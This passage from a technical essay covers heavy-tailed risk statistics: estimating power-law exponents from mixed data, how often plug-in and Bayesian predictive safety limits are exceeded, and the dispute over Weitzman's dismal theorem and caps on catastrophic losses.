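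|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 period | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 5 periods | 1.96 |
| 0.95 | 20 periods | 1.84 |
| 0.99 | 100 periods | 1.57 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 periods | 1.37 |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | 1.33 |

As the states become permanent, the exponent approaches the minimum across states, as in Taleb's rule. But even when a state lasts four times as long as the average unit, the exponent is 1.57. When the states alternate every period, it is 2, which is the death rate divided by the average growth rate. The lowest exponent determines the tail only if a unit that enters the fast state can expect to stay there for most of its growth.

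Beare and Toda prove more generally that greater persistence never raises the exponent if growth and survival depend only on the current state. In their counterexample, which violates this condition, a unit grows only in periods when its state changes, so greater persistence means less growth. With growth of 3% at each change and the same death rate of 0.04, the exponent is 1.33 if the state changes every period and 2.6 if it changes half the time.

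One application of the model uses the populations of Japanese municipalities from the five-yearly censuses of 1970 to 2010. The exponent estimated directly from the populations is about 1.3. A model with independent growth in each period implies an exponent of 8 to 9, a far thinner tail than the real one, while a model with several persistent states comes close to 1.3. At least in this case, persistent differences in growth seem to explain most of the heaviness of the tail.

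Some states are impossible to return to, such as a firm's early years. Beare and Toda (2024), in *Reducible Markov modulation, pole order, and tail behavior in random growth models*, show that the equation for the exponent then stays the same, but the tail can have extra logarithmic factors. In the simplest version, a unit's log-size is the sum of two independent exponential variables with the same rate alpha, and the chance of exceeding x is x^(−alpha) × (1 + alpha × ln(x)). For an alpha of 1.5 and a size of 1,000, this is 11 times the chance under a pure power law with the same exponent, and the local exponent is 1.37. An analyst who knows the limiting exponent exactly can therefore still be far off in estimating the chance of a particular event.

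### Estimating exponents from mixed data

With plenty of data, fitting a single power law to a mixture gives an estimate close to the harmonic mean of the separate exponents, weighted by the number of events in each group. This mean lies between the lowest exponent and the plain average, as when the equal mixture of 1.5 and 3 gave an estimate of 2. *Increasing power-law range in avalanche amplitude and energy distributions* (2017) derives the harmonic-mean relation for merging the results of several experiments. For exponents of 1 and 2 with weights of 5% and 95%, the harmonic mean is 1.90, so an analyst who uses all the data would see almost no sign of the heavier-tailed component.

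*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) argues that a single power law with the average exponent approximates a mixture well, but acknowledges that its proof is not rigorous. The approximation may be good for most events, which dominate the likelihood, but it can be badly wrong in the tail, as the factor of 36 at a size of 1,000 shows.

Here too, raising the threshold requires more data. In the same example, the estimate from events above 19 tends to 1.33, but a sample must have 1,900 events to contain ten that large on average. The estimate from events above 1,000 would be close to 1, but the sample would need about 200,000 events. A sample of only ten events has a 60% chance of containing none from the heavier component.

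Haxholli and Lorenzi found this problem in simulations. They mixed data with exponents of 1 and 2 in equal parts and applied the Pickands estimator, which uses the gaps between a few of the largest observations and is noisier than the Hill estimator. The pooled estimate missed the true tail with 1,000 points from each component, but recovered it when they increased the sample to 20,000. When only 20% of the data came from the heavier component, 5,000 points were too few, but a sample of 50 million succeeded.

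To fix this, Haxholli and Lorenzi estimate each group's tail separately and take the heaviest. This worked with 1,000 and 5,000 points in the same two tests, but it requires knowing which group each observation belongs to. They point out that it is also biased, because the most extreme of many noisy estimates tends to be too extreme. Suppose there are ten groups of ten events, all with a true exponent of 1.5. The lowest of the ten estimates is typically about 1.0, and the chance that at least one group appears to have an infinite mean is slightly more than half. Searching the published estimates for the lowest possible exponent would carry the same risk. To reduce the bias, Haxholli and Lorenzi split each group's data into parts and average the estimates before choosing the heaviest tail.

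It would help to test first whether the groups have different exponents. *Universality of power-law exponents by means of maximum likelihood estimation* (2019) gives a procedure that compares a model with one exponent for all data sets against a model with a separate exponent for each, and merges the data only if the simpler model is adequate. With small groups, though, such a test often misses a real difference. For two groups of ten events each, with true exponents of 1 and 2, a standard test on the ratio of the two estimates would detect the difference at the 5% level only about a third of the time. Failing to find different exponents in a few dozen events is therefore weak evidence that there is only one.

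Einmahl and He (2023), in *Extreme Value Inference for Heterogeneous Power Law Data*, show that when every observation may come from a different distribution, the Hill estimator estimates the tail of the average, or mixture, distribution. In one of their examples the exponents are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the estimate converges to 1 with the same scatter as for identical distributions. Convergence would normally be slower because few of the exponents lie close to 1, but the example includes a logarithmic factor that compensates for this. They also find that differences in scale between observations can produce a heavy tail on their own, and that the estimate then scatters less than the standard formula implies.

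A heavier component of a mixture can also look like contamination. *Studies of Barkhausen Pulses in Ferroelectrics* (2018), a thesis on the electrical pulses that certain ceramics give off as their polarisation reverses, describes 2,722 pulses from one sample. The estimated tail exponent fell as the threshold rose, as it would if there were a heavier component. After the 41 largest pulses were removed, the estimate levelled off at 0.64. Removing the top 1.5% of a pure power law would raise the estimate by about 7%, so part of the change comes from the removal itself. The thesis treats the 41 pulses as probably coming from a different process, possibly related to wear in the sample, but their origin was unknown. If they belong to the quantity being forecast, they govern its far tail.

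## Averaging forecasts over the uncertainty in the exponent

An analyst can average forecasts over every exponent, weighting each by its plausibility given the data, instead of using only the lowest one. The main argument for doing so is that events exceed plug-in safety limits, which treat a single estimate of the exponent as exact, more often than the analyst intended. For a power law, a short formula gives the exact frequency.

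### How often events exceed a plug-in limit

Suppose the threshold is 1 and an analyst wants a limit that a fraction q of events will exceed. The estimated exponent is n/S, where S is the sum of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the plug-in limit is ln(1/q) × S/n. If the true exponent is alpha, the next event exceeds this limit with probability

e^(−alpha × S × ln(1/q)/n).

This probability varies from sample to sample because S does. The product alpha × S has a gamma distribution that depends only on n, and for such a variable G the average of e^(−t × G) is (1 + t)^(−n). Setting t to ln(1/q)/n gives the average over all samples:

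actual frequency = [1 + ln(1/q)/n]^(−n).

Gerrard and Tsanakas derive this result, which does not contain alpha, so an analyst can calculate how often such limits fail without knowing the true exponent. Their figures for the power law are below.

| Events in the sample | Events exceeding a 1% limit | Events exceeding a 0.5% limit | Events exceeding a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.26% | 1.42% | 0.52% |
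| 20 | 1.59% | 0.91% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 1.22% | 0.65% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 1.11% | 0.57% | 0.13% |

The relative error grows with the rarity of the event. A one-in-a-million limit estimated from ten events is actually exceeded about one time in 5,900, or 170 times as often as intended. In large samples, the excess is roughly (ln(1/q))²/(2n) times the intended frequency q, where n is the number of events. Keeping the excess to 10% takes about 106 events for a 1% limit and about 240 for a 0.1% limit.

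These are averages, and the typical sample does much better. With ten events and a 0.1% limit, half of all samples give a limit that at most 0.13% of events exceed. The 14% of samples whose limits are so low that more than 1% of events exceed them account for about 69% of all exceedances. The limits can be too high on average and still be exceeded too often, because a huge limit in one sample raises the average but doesn't prevent exceedances in another.

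Changing the point estimate helps only partly. With ten events, 0.34% of events exceed the 0.1% limit computed from the unbiased estimate (n − 1)/S, and 0.20% still exceed the limit computed from (n − 2)/S.

The shape of the tail makes no difference here. The same table applies to an exponential distribution, because taking logarithms does not change which events exceed the limit. Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that the failure rate does not depend on the true parameters for a wide class of distributions, including the normal, lognormal and Weibull. The number of unknown parameters matters more. These three distributions each have two. With a normal or lognormal distribution, 1.04% of events exceed a 0.1% limit based on ten observations. With a Weibull, the figure is 3.24% using maximum likelihood and 1.29% using probability-weighted moments, another standard fitting method.

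More data reduce the problem, and firms can sometimes get more by sharing. If two insurers with the same exponent pool ten losses each, the frequency with which losses exceed their 1% limits falls from 2.26% to 1.59%. But both limits now contain the same estimation error, so the two firms are more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. In this example the chance that both fail is about 0.05%, the same as without pooling. Gerrard and Tsanakas show that pooling lowers this chance if one insurer has more data than the other.

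### The predictive distribution for a power law

Bayesian averaging starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible exponents before the analyst sees the data. Take a prior proportional to 1/alpha, which gives equal weight to the ranges 0.5 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 4. The likelihood of n events is proportional to alpha^n × e^(−alpha × S). Multiplying by the prior gives

weight on alpha ∝ alpha^(n − 1) × e^(−alpha × S),

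which is a gamma distribution with mean n/S, the usual point estimate. The chance of exceeding x at a given alpha is x^(−alpha), or e^(−alpha × ln(x)). Averaging it over these weights uses the same gamma formula as before, and the result for any threshold is

P(X > x) = [1 + estimated alpha × ln(x/x_min)/n]^(−n).

This is the predictive distribution, which Shen and colleagues compared with the plug-in forecast. It approaches the plug-in formula as n grows. The table gives the limits it implies when the estimated alpha is 1.5 and the threshold is 1.

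| Events in the sample | 1% limit, plug-in | 1% limit, predictive | 0.1% limit, plug-in | 0.1% limit, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 49 | 100 | 761 |
| 20 | 22 | 32 | 100 | 245 |
| 50 | 22 | 25 | 100 | 140 |
| 100 | 22 | 23 | 100 | 118 |

The next event exceeds the predictive limit exactly as often as intended. Setting the formula equal to q and solving gives a limit whose logarithm is S × c, where c = q^(−1/n) − 1. For a given sample, the next event exceeds this limit with probability e^(−alpha × S × c). Averaging over samples gives (1 + c)^(−n), which is exactly q because 1 + c is q^(−1/n). This result holds over repeated samples for every true alpha and every sample size, even though the limit came from a Bayesian calculation.

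An analyst could get the same limits without a prior by using the plug-in method with a stricter target. With ten events, the plug-in limit for 0.29% equals the predictive limit for 1%, and the plug-in limit for 0.005% equals the predictive limit for 0.1%. Gerrard and Tsanakas prefer the predictive version because it lets every firm work to the same stated percentage, and it would seem unfair for a regulator to set a different target for each firm.

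Averaging has the same effect as plugging in a lower exponent, but how much lower depends on how rare the event is. With ten events and an estimate of 1.5, an exponent of 1.18 reproduces the predictive 1% limit, 1.04 the 0.1% limit, and 0.70 the one-in-a-million limit. The local slope of the predictive curve is n/(S + ln(x)), which falls from 1.5 at the threshold to 0.74 at a size of 1,000 and then towards zero. The predictive tail is therefore heavier than any power law, and the predictive distribution has an infinite mean however many events the analyst has.

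Although exactly reliable, the method usually sets limits that are much too high. With ten events and a true alpha of 1.5, the median predictive 0.1% limit is about 610, six times the correct value of 100. The long-run frequency of exceedances is still one in a thousand because about 16% of samples give limits below 100, and these samples account for 88% of the exceedances. An analyst can't tell whether their own limit is too high or too low.

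### The choice of prior

The result depends on the prior, and priors that sound neutral can miss the target frequency. Gerrard and Tsanakas give a formula for a family of priors. When ten events are used to set a limit meant to be exceeded 0.1% of the time, a prior flat in alpha leads to an actual frequency of 0.19%, and a prior flat in xi = 1/alpha leads to 0.05%. A prior proportional to 1/alpha has the same form in alpha and xi, so the result is the same whichever the analyst uses.

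This prior works because of a symmetry among power laws. Raising every size to a fixed power can turn any power law for sizes above 1 into any other, just as shifting and stretching can turn any normal distribution into any other. Severini, Mukerjee and Ghosh proved in 2002 that families with this kind of symmetry have a prior, called the right Haar prior, that makes predictive limits exactly reliable. For the power law, the right Haar prior is 1/alpha.

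Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, apply the theorem to distributions that climate researchers use. They simulated 5,000 samples of 50 values from each of twelve distributions, fitted each sample by maximum likelihood and calculated how often new values would exceed the estimated return levels. New values exceeded the rarer levels too often for all twelve distributions. For the normal distribution, they exceeded the 200-year level 1.48 times as often as they should. The formula gives a corresponding ratio of 1.30 for a power law.

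The worst results came from the two standard models of extreme value statistics. One is the generalised extreme value distribution, which describes the largest value in a block of time, such as the highest temperature of each year. In the simulation, values exceeded the estimated 50-year level 1.38 times as often as they should have and the 200-year level 2.24 times as often, so the estimated 200-year event was an 89-year event. The simulated distribution had a shape parameter of −0.25, which gives it a fixed upper limit, so heavy tails cannot explain the error. The error arose because 50 values are too few to estimate three parameters accurately. Estimating the parameters by probability-weighted moments made little difference.

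The other model is the generalized Pareto distribution. Neither model has a right Haar prior, because shifting and stretching cannot change the shape parameter. Jewson and colleagues looked for a substitute by trial and error. The best they found was proportional to 1/scale and treated all shape values as equally likely. It was close to exact with 100 values and much better than maximum likelihood with 50, but weaker with 25. Fixing the shape at its estimated value and averaging over only the other parameters left a large error. Jeffreys' prior, a common default, did worse than maximum likelihood.

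With 25 values from an extreme value distribution with a shape of −0.25, the simpler normal distribution with its exact prior gave more reliable return levels than the correct model with the approximate prior. An analyst with few data may therefore get worse results by estimating a shape parameter than by assuming a slightly wrong one.

*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) extends the simulations to 18 models and every sample size from 5 to 200. For an extreme value distribution with a shape of −0.3, which again has a fixed upper limit, the plug-in 500-year level estimated from ten values is really a 15- to 20-year level. In a larger sample (85 values according to the results section, 50 according to the conclusions), a plug-in 200-year level is really a 100-year level, and the substitute prior corrects it to between 180 and 190 years.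 The prior still does poorly with small samples and very rare events. Insurance companies fund this research, but anyone can check the basic finding with the few lines of code included, which reproduce the 2.3% in the first table.

The evidence on the substitute prior is limited for heavy tails, such as an alpha of 1.5, which is a shape of 0.67. Jewson and colleagues tested the generalized Pareto distribution with shapes up to 0.6, but discarded every simulated sample whose estimated shape was above 0.45, which must have removed a large share of the heavy-tailed samples. The *Reference Charts* keep estimates up to 1 but show results only for true shapes between −0.4 and 0.4, so the heaviest tail they cover has an alpha of 2.5. Many published exponents for disasters and losses are lower than that. If the data follow an exact power law, the 1/alpha prior works for every alpha, including these.

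### Reliable limits and unbiased probabilities

Jewson and colleagues define a reliable method as one whose stated probabilities match the frequency of later events. Their example is a government with 1,000 flood defences, each designed to have a 1% chance of failing each year. If the probabilities are reliable, the government can plan for ten failures a year. If each defence were instead built to a plug-in limit estimated from ten power-law events, with one new event a year, the government should expect about 23 failures a year.

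They prefer this standard to unbiasedness for several reasons. People can check stated probabilities against what later happens, but measuring bias requires the true parameters, which are known only in simulations. Bias is also an average over repeated samples from a process with fixed parameters, but an agency deals with many rivers or risks, each with its own parameters and a single record. Reliable probabilities remain reliable when the agency combines them across such cases. Finally, an unbiased estimate of a return level need not be exceeded at the stated rate, as the ten-event examples above show.

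These arguments are convincing for limits, but the guarantee does not extend to every use of the predictive distribution. Suppose many analysts each have ten events from a process with a true alpha of 1.5, and each estimates the chance that the next event exceeds 1,000. The true chance is 3.2 in 100,000. The plug-in estimates average 28 in 100,000, and the predictive estimates average about 160. The median predictive estimate, about 69, is also far too high.

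Each analyst's limit depends on their data, while 1,000 is the same for everyone. Reliability means that one event in a thousand exceeds the limit that each analyst gave a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. It does not guarantee that the average forecast is accurate for a size fixed in advance, such as the height of an existing dam. The predictive figure is still right for an analyst who has only the ten events and accepts the prior, since low exponents could also have produced those events. But analysts who know they all face the same process should pool their data instead of each averaging over the exponent separately.

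### The De Bilt heatwave

Jewson and colleagues also revisited the 2018 heatwave at De Bilt in the Netherlands, using 122 years of annual maximum temperatures and letting the typical maximum rise with global temperature. An extreme value distribution fitted by maximum likelihood gave the heatwave a return period of 90 years in the climate of 2022. Their preferred model, a normal distribution with the exact prior, gave 44 years. The extreme value distribution with the substitute prior and a logistic distribution with its exact prior gave 34 and 52 years, but the paper is inconsistent about which model gave which figure.

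Averaging therefore shortens the return period of the extreme value model from 90 years to either 34 or 52. The fall from 90 to 44 also includes the effect of switching to a normal distribution. They chose the normal model partly because it scored best on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, although the extreme value model scored nearly as well. Researchers picked this event, like the Venezuelan storm, because it was extreme, so it cannot be used to tell which figure is right.

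The same example shows why an error bar around a plug-in forecast cannot replace averaging. Jewson and colleagues calculated 90% confidence intervals around the maximum-likelihood curve, and the averaged probabilities lay outside them beyond return periods of about 1,500 years. Each curve within the intervals has a single set of parameters, and averaging many such curves gives a heavier tail than any of them has.

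### Theory for events above a threshold

The exact results assume that the data follow the chosen distribution perfectly, but real data follow a generalized Pareto distribution only approximately above any threshold. In *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction*, Dombry, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) allow for this and prove that the Bayesian predictive distribution for events above a high threshold approaches the true one as the number of such events grows, provided the threshold also rises.

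Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, study prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain a future event with a stated probability. They prove that the actual probability approaches the stated one as the number of events above the threshold grows, even for events well beyond the largest observed. But the proof covers plug-in intervals as well as Bayesian ones, so it gives no reason to prefer averaging. It also gives no guarantee for ten events. Their bound on the error shrinks at best as the inverse fourth root of the number of events above the threshold, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many. The real error may be much smaller than the bound.

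In their analysis of summer temperatures in Milan, averaging made almost no difference to forecasts within the range of the data but a large difference just beyond it. Of 3,140 daily maximum temperatures, 169 were above 34°C, and the record was 38.3°C. For a future day above 34°C, the 95% interval was 34.1 to 37.5°C with the plug-in method and 34.1 to 37.6°C with the Bayesian one. For days above a much higher threshold, roughly 37.5°C, the plug-in interval was 37.6 to 38.4°C and the Bayesian interval was 37.4 to 41.6°C.

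### When the assumptions fail

Gerrard and Tsanakas assume that the analyst knows the family of distributions, and they describe their failure rates as possibly a "best-case scenario". Averaging over exponents does not protect against choosing the wrong family. For the equal mixture of exponents 1.5 and 3, a single power law fitted to all the events gives an estimate of 2. With unlimited data, the plug-in and predictive 0.1% limits are both 31.6, but 0.28% of events exceed that value, so collecting more data does not correct the error.

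The events also have to be independent. Suppose the ten events are five pairs, and both events in a pair have the same size, as might happen if one storm caused two recorded floods. The predictive 1% limit is calculated as if all ten were independent, and 2.1% of independent new events exceed it, compared with 3.8% for the plug-in limit. Gerrard and Tsanakas note that their results extend to dependent data if the analyst knows the form of the dependence, but not if it has to be estimated. Padoan and Rizzelli extend theirs to some time series, including a common model of volatile share prices, and leave more general dependence open. In the Milan analysis they treated days as independent, although hot days come in runs.

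Errors in the recorded sizes add uncertainty that the formula leaves out. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (2026) fits earthquake magnitudes with and without accounting for such errors. Accounting for them raised the estimated return levels and widened the intervals around them at long return periods. Other data could behave differently, since errors in size can also make an estimated tail too heavy.

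The last assumption is that the threshold is given. If an analyst uses the smallest of ten events as the threshold, only nine logarithms carry information about alpha. Among later events above that threshold, 3.3% exceed the plug-in 1% limit and 1.6% exceed the predictive one. Using nine events instead of ten in the predictive formula makes its limit exact again.

No such simple correction exists when the analyst picks the threshold by looking at how well the model fits the data above it. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2016), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, extend the averaging to the threshold. They treat each candidate threshold as a separate model, remove one observation at a time, and measure how well the model predicts the one removed. The final forecast is an average over all the thresholds, weighted towards those that predicted well. They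 applied this to the wave heights of 628 storms in the North Sea and 315 in the Gulf of Mexico. They cite a common rule of thumb that there should be at least 50 events above any threshold considered, so with ten events the method would have almost nothing to compare.

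## Infinite averages and the choice of floors and caps

The predictive distribution, which averages over every exponent, gives reliable safety limits, but its mean is infinite no matter how many events the analyst has seen. A finite forecast of average losses or deaths therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. The analyst can set a floor, which is the lowest exponent allowed, or a cap, which is a physical upper limit on event size.

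### Why more data do not make the mean finite

With a threshold of 1, the predictive chance of exceeding x is [1 + estimated alpha × ln(x)/n]^(−n), and the mean is 1 plus the area under this curve beyond the threshold. If y stands for ln(x), that area is the integral over all positive y of

e^y × (1 + estimated alpha × y/n)^(−n).

The first factor grows exponentially and the second shrinks only as a power of y, so their product eventually grows without limit for any n.

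The local exponent of this curve is n/(S + ln(x)), where S is the sum of the logarithms. It drops below 1 when ln(x) exceeds n − S, which equals n × (1 − 1/estimated alpha). With an estimate of 1.5 from ten events, this happens at about 28 times the threshold, and 1.7% of events are forecast to be larger. With the same estimate from 100 events, it happens at about 3 × 10^14 times the threshold. In that case, the part of the area under the curve that makes the mean infinite becomes noticeable only beyond about 10^33 times the threshold, far larger than any war or flood could be.

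The predictive mean is infinite whenever exponents of 1 or less have any weight. With an estimate of 1.5, their weight is 14% after ten events and about 0.008% after 100, so the mean is infinite in both cases. The table shows the predictive mean when the analyst rules out exponents below a floor. For comparison, the plug-in mean is 3.

| Floor on alpha | Mean after 10 events | Mean after 100 events |
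|---|---|---|
| 1 or lower | infinite | infinite |
| 1.001 | 6.6 | 3.25 |
| 1.01 | 5.0 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.22 |
| 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.16 |

A floor of exactly 1 still gives an infinite average, because exponents barely above 1 have enormous means and still get some weight. After ten events, each tenfold reduction in the gap between the floor and 1 adds about 1.6 to the average, so the average grows without limit as the floor approaches 1. After 100 events, each reduction adds only 0.007, so the choice of floor hardly matters unless the floor is 1 or lower.

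Observed events can make a low exponent very implausible, but only a prior that gives it no weight can make it impossible. The floor therefore comes from the prior, and so does the number used by anyone who describes the far tail by the lowest possible exponent.

In his work on uncertain exponents, Taleb sets the floor at 1 or higher "to avoid problems of infinite expectation". This keeps the calculations finite, but it isn't evidence about wars or floods. Chen and Wang point out that the finite averages of real records are not evidence for a floor either. As practical ways to avoid infinite moments, they suggest putting a bound on the model or replacing its far tail with a lighter one.

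### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists met the same problem when they tried to value preventing catastrophic climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption a society should give up now to have one more unit, for certain, in about two centuries. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, the average value of an extra unit of consumption across all possible futures. He used a standard formula for marginal utility, C^(−eta), where C is consumption as a multiple of today's and eta measures risk aversion. With an eta of 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level.

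Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean mu and a known standard deviation s, expected marginal utility is exp(−eta × mu + eta² × s²/2), which is finite. Weitzman then supposes that s is unknown. The analyst starts with a prior proportional to s^(−k), sees n observations and averages over s. The predictive distribution for Y is then a Student-t distribution, whose density in the tails falls only as |y|^(−(n + k)). Marginal utility, exp(−eta × Y), grows exponentially as Y falls, so its average is infinite for every n and k.

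The mean event size is infinite for the same reason. In both cases, averaging over one unknown parameter (alpha for event sizes, s for consumption) gives the logarithm a power-law tail, and the quantity of interest is exponential in that logarithm.

Weitzman credits this example to Geweke, whose *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) showed that small changes in the assumed distributions or prior information can cause expected utility under this formula to no longer exist. Schwarz had proved in 1999 that the predictive tail is a power law. Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) describes Weitzman's contribution as combining the two results and applying them to climate policy.

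Weitzman keeps the answer finite by putting a lower bound on consumption, which he derives from a parameter called lambda. Lambda resembles the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. With an eta of 2, the bound is 1/(1 + lambda), so a lambda of 100 puts it at about 1% of today's consumption and a lambda of 1,000 at about 0.1%. By the dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as lambda rises, for any fixed amount of data. If lambda is fixed, expected marginal utility approaches its true value as data accumulate, but Weitzman thinks nobody knows lambda to within a factor of ten.

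From 22 published studies and an allowance for feedbacks such as methane released by thawing permafrost, he also assumes that doubling greenhouse gases has a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these figures "wildly uncertain".

### The replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus, whose DICE model is one of the best-known economic models of climate change, objected to both of the theorem's main assumptions, starting with the utility formula. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines an asteroid that might drive consumption to zero and that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the formula, the world should pay even if the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000), whereas real societies accept tiny risks when removing them is very expensive.

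Nordhaus also questions the fat tail. He notes that Costello and three colleagues proved in 2010 that a finite upper limit on the uncertain climate parameter removes the result, and he derives such a limit from a 400,000-year Antarctic ice core record. Regressing temperature on carbon dioxide gives about 10.8°C per doubling after a correction for the stronger warming near the poles. This figure should be too high because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so he treats it as an upper bound and suggests cutting the distribution off at around 12°C.

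Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated tail exponent was 4.2 for all falls above 15%, 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for falls above 70%, and 2.3 for the 30 largest falls in a related sample. He concludes that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if eta were at least 4, a value he considers implausibly high.

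That conclusion is off by one. His condition for a finite answer is that eta is below k + 1, where the density of consumption c near zero behaves as c^k. If 1/c has a tail exponent of 3, the density behaves as c², so k is 2 and the limit on eta is 3. For the lower estimates of the tail exponent, the limit is about 2.3, well within the range of 1.5 to 4 that economists use. He also uses a point estimate of the exponent. If an analyst instead averages over exponents down to zero, the answer is infinite for every positive eta.

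Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, bounds marginal utility directly. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of warming with a fat-tailed one whose exponent is 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. He sets consumption to 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming and eta to 2. Without a bound, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one. He then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. The table applies his formulas.

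| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |

If marginal utility stops rising before warming reaches about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one. It gives a 36% chance of more than 2°C of warming, compared with 23% for the fat-tailed distribution, and moderate warming then matters more than the extremes. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin does not determine the right policy. His formulas also support Weitzman, because the fat-tailed result keeps growing as the bound rises and the thin-tailed result does not.

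Another objection is that an infinite value for the first extra unit of future consumption does not mean sacrificing everything. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, pointed out that once a society has moved a finite amount of consumption into the future for certain, the next unit has a finite value. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts the premise, because cutting emissions changes the odds of a catastrophe without guaranteeing anyone a minimum income. He assumes that consumption at high temperatures falls as T^(−gamma) and that spending on abatement changes only the distribution of T. For eta above 1, expected utility is then finite only if

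gamma × (eta − 1) < tail exponent of T.

One well-known analysis of climate feedbacks implies a tail exponent of 1. With that exponent and the DICE model's gamma of 2, eta must be below 1.5. With Weitzman's own estimate of gamma, about 6.7, eta must be below 1.15. Millner therefore thinks the theorem survives the objections about its relevance and about fat tails.

Millner finds the objection to the utility formula convincing. A more general family of utility functions gives finite answers even with fat tails, and with plausible parameters the far tail makes little difference. But someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is. He also shows that social welfare can be unbounded even if every individual's utility is bounded, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total.

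Weitzman anticipated much of this in his original article. An analyst can remove the infinity by bounding utility, truncating the distribution or choosing a prior that falls faster than any power, but the resulting finite number depends heavily on the bound, truncation point or prior. He also argued that a limit on warming would not limit the damage, since nobody knows what 10°C or 20°C would do to human welfare.

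In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of the critique, Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses the same utility formula in his own models, so their results are also fragile if the formula can't be trusted in the extremes. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) illustrates this fragility with two distributions for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 1.4% with a power law and 0.00007% with a normal distribution, about 20,000 times lower.

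The critics are right that the infinite average is a product of the formula and should not guide policy, but Weitzman is also right that removing it with a bound makes the answer depend on that bound. It is easier to work out how strong this dependence is for wars, floods or losses, where we are interested in the size itself and a physical cap exists.

### How much the cap matters

The simplest way to impose a cap H is hard truncation, which cuts the power law off at H and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. With a threshold of 1, the mean is then

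[alpha/(1 − alpha)] × (H^(1 − alpha) − 1) / (1 − H^(−alpha)),

or ln(H)/(1 − 1/H) if alpha is exactly 1.

| Alpha | Mean with a cap of 10^5 | Mean with a cap of 10^6 | Mean with a cap of 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 59 | 155 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At an alpha of 0.5, the mean is exactly the square root of the cap, so the choice of cap affects it as much as anything in the data. At an alpha of 1.5, the mean stays near 3 because events above 10^5 contribute almost nothing.

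The mean is also very sensitive to alpha near 0.5. With a cap of 10^5, an alpha of 0.4 gives a mean of 673 and an alpha of 0.6 gives 149. Their average is 411, which is 30% above the mean at 0.5. Averaging over the same ±0.1 around an alpha of 1.5 raises the mean by less than 3%.

An analyst's exposure can exceed the cap on one contract or one event. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) gives the example of a reinsurer whose contracts each have a maximum claim. Each contract the reinsurer adds on the same source of risk raises the most it can lose.

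### The shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo propose a smoother way to impose the cap. Let Y be the capped quantity, with lowest value L and cap H. They define a new variable

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

Z equals L when Y equals L, and grows without limit as Y approaches H. For sizes far below the cap, Y and Z are almost equal. With L = 1 and H = 100,000, a Y of 1,000 becomes a Z of about 1,005, 50,000 becomes about 69,300, and 99,000 becomes about 460,500.

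The analyst transforms every observation, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail of Z, and estimates its exponent and scale. Since Z has no cap, the ordinary theory of extreme values applies to it. Converting the fitted distribution back to Y gives a distribution that ends at H, and its mean is finite even if the fitted exponent is below 1. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data. The method also gives the higher moments. For war deaths, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* reports a standard deviation three times that of the sample. Cirillo and Taleb later applied the method to pandemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), with the world's population as the cap.

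Taleb and Cirillo compare their method with hard truncation and with an absorbing barrier, which places every event that would have passed the cap exactly on it. They object that both produce an abrupt cliff at the cap, and say that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, particularly for an alpha below 1. But for the same exponent, truncation gives a lower mean. With an alpha of 0.5 and a cap of 10^5, the mean is 316 under hard truncation, about 560 under the smooth transformation and 631 under the absorbing barrier. At an alpha of 1.5, all three give about 3.0.

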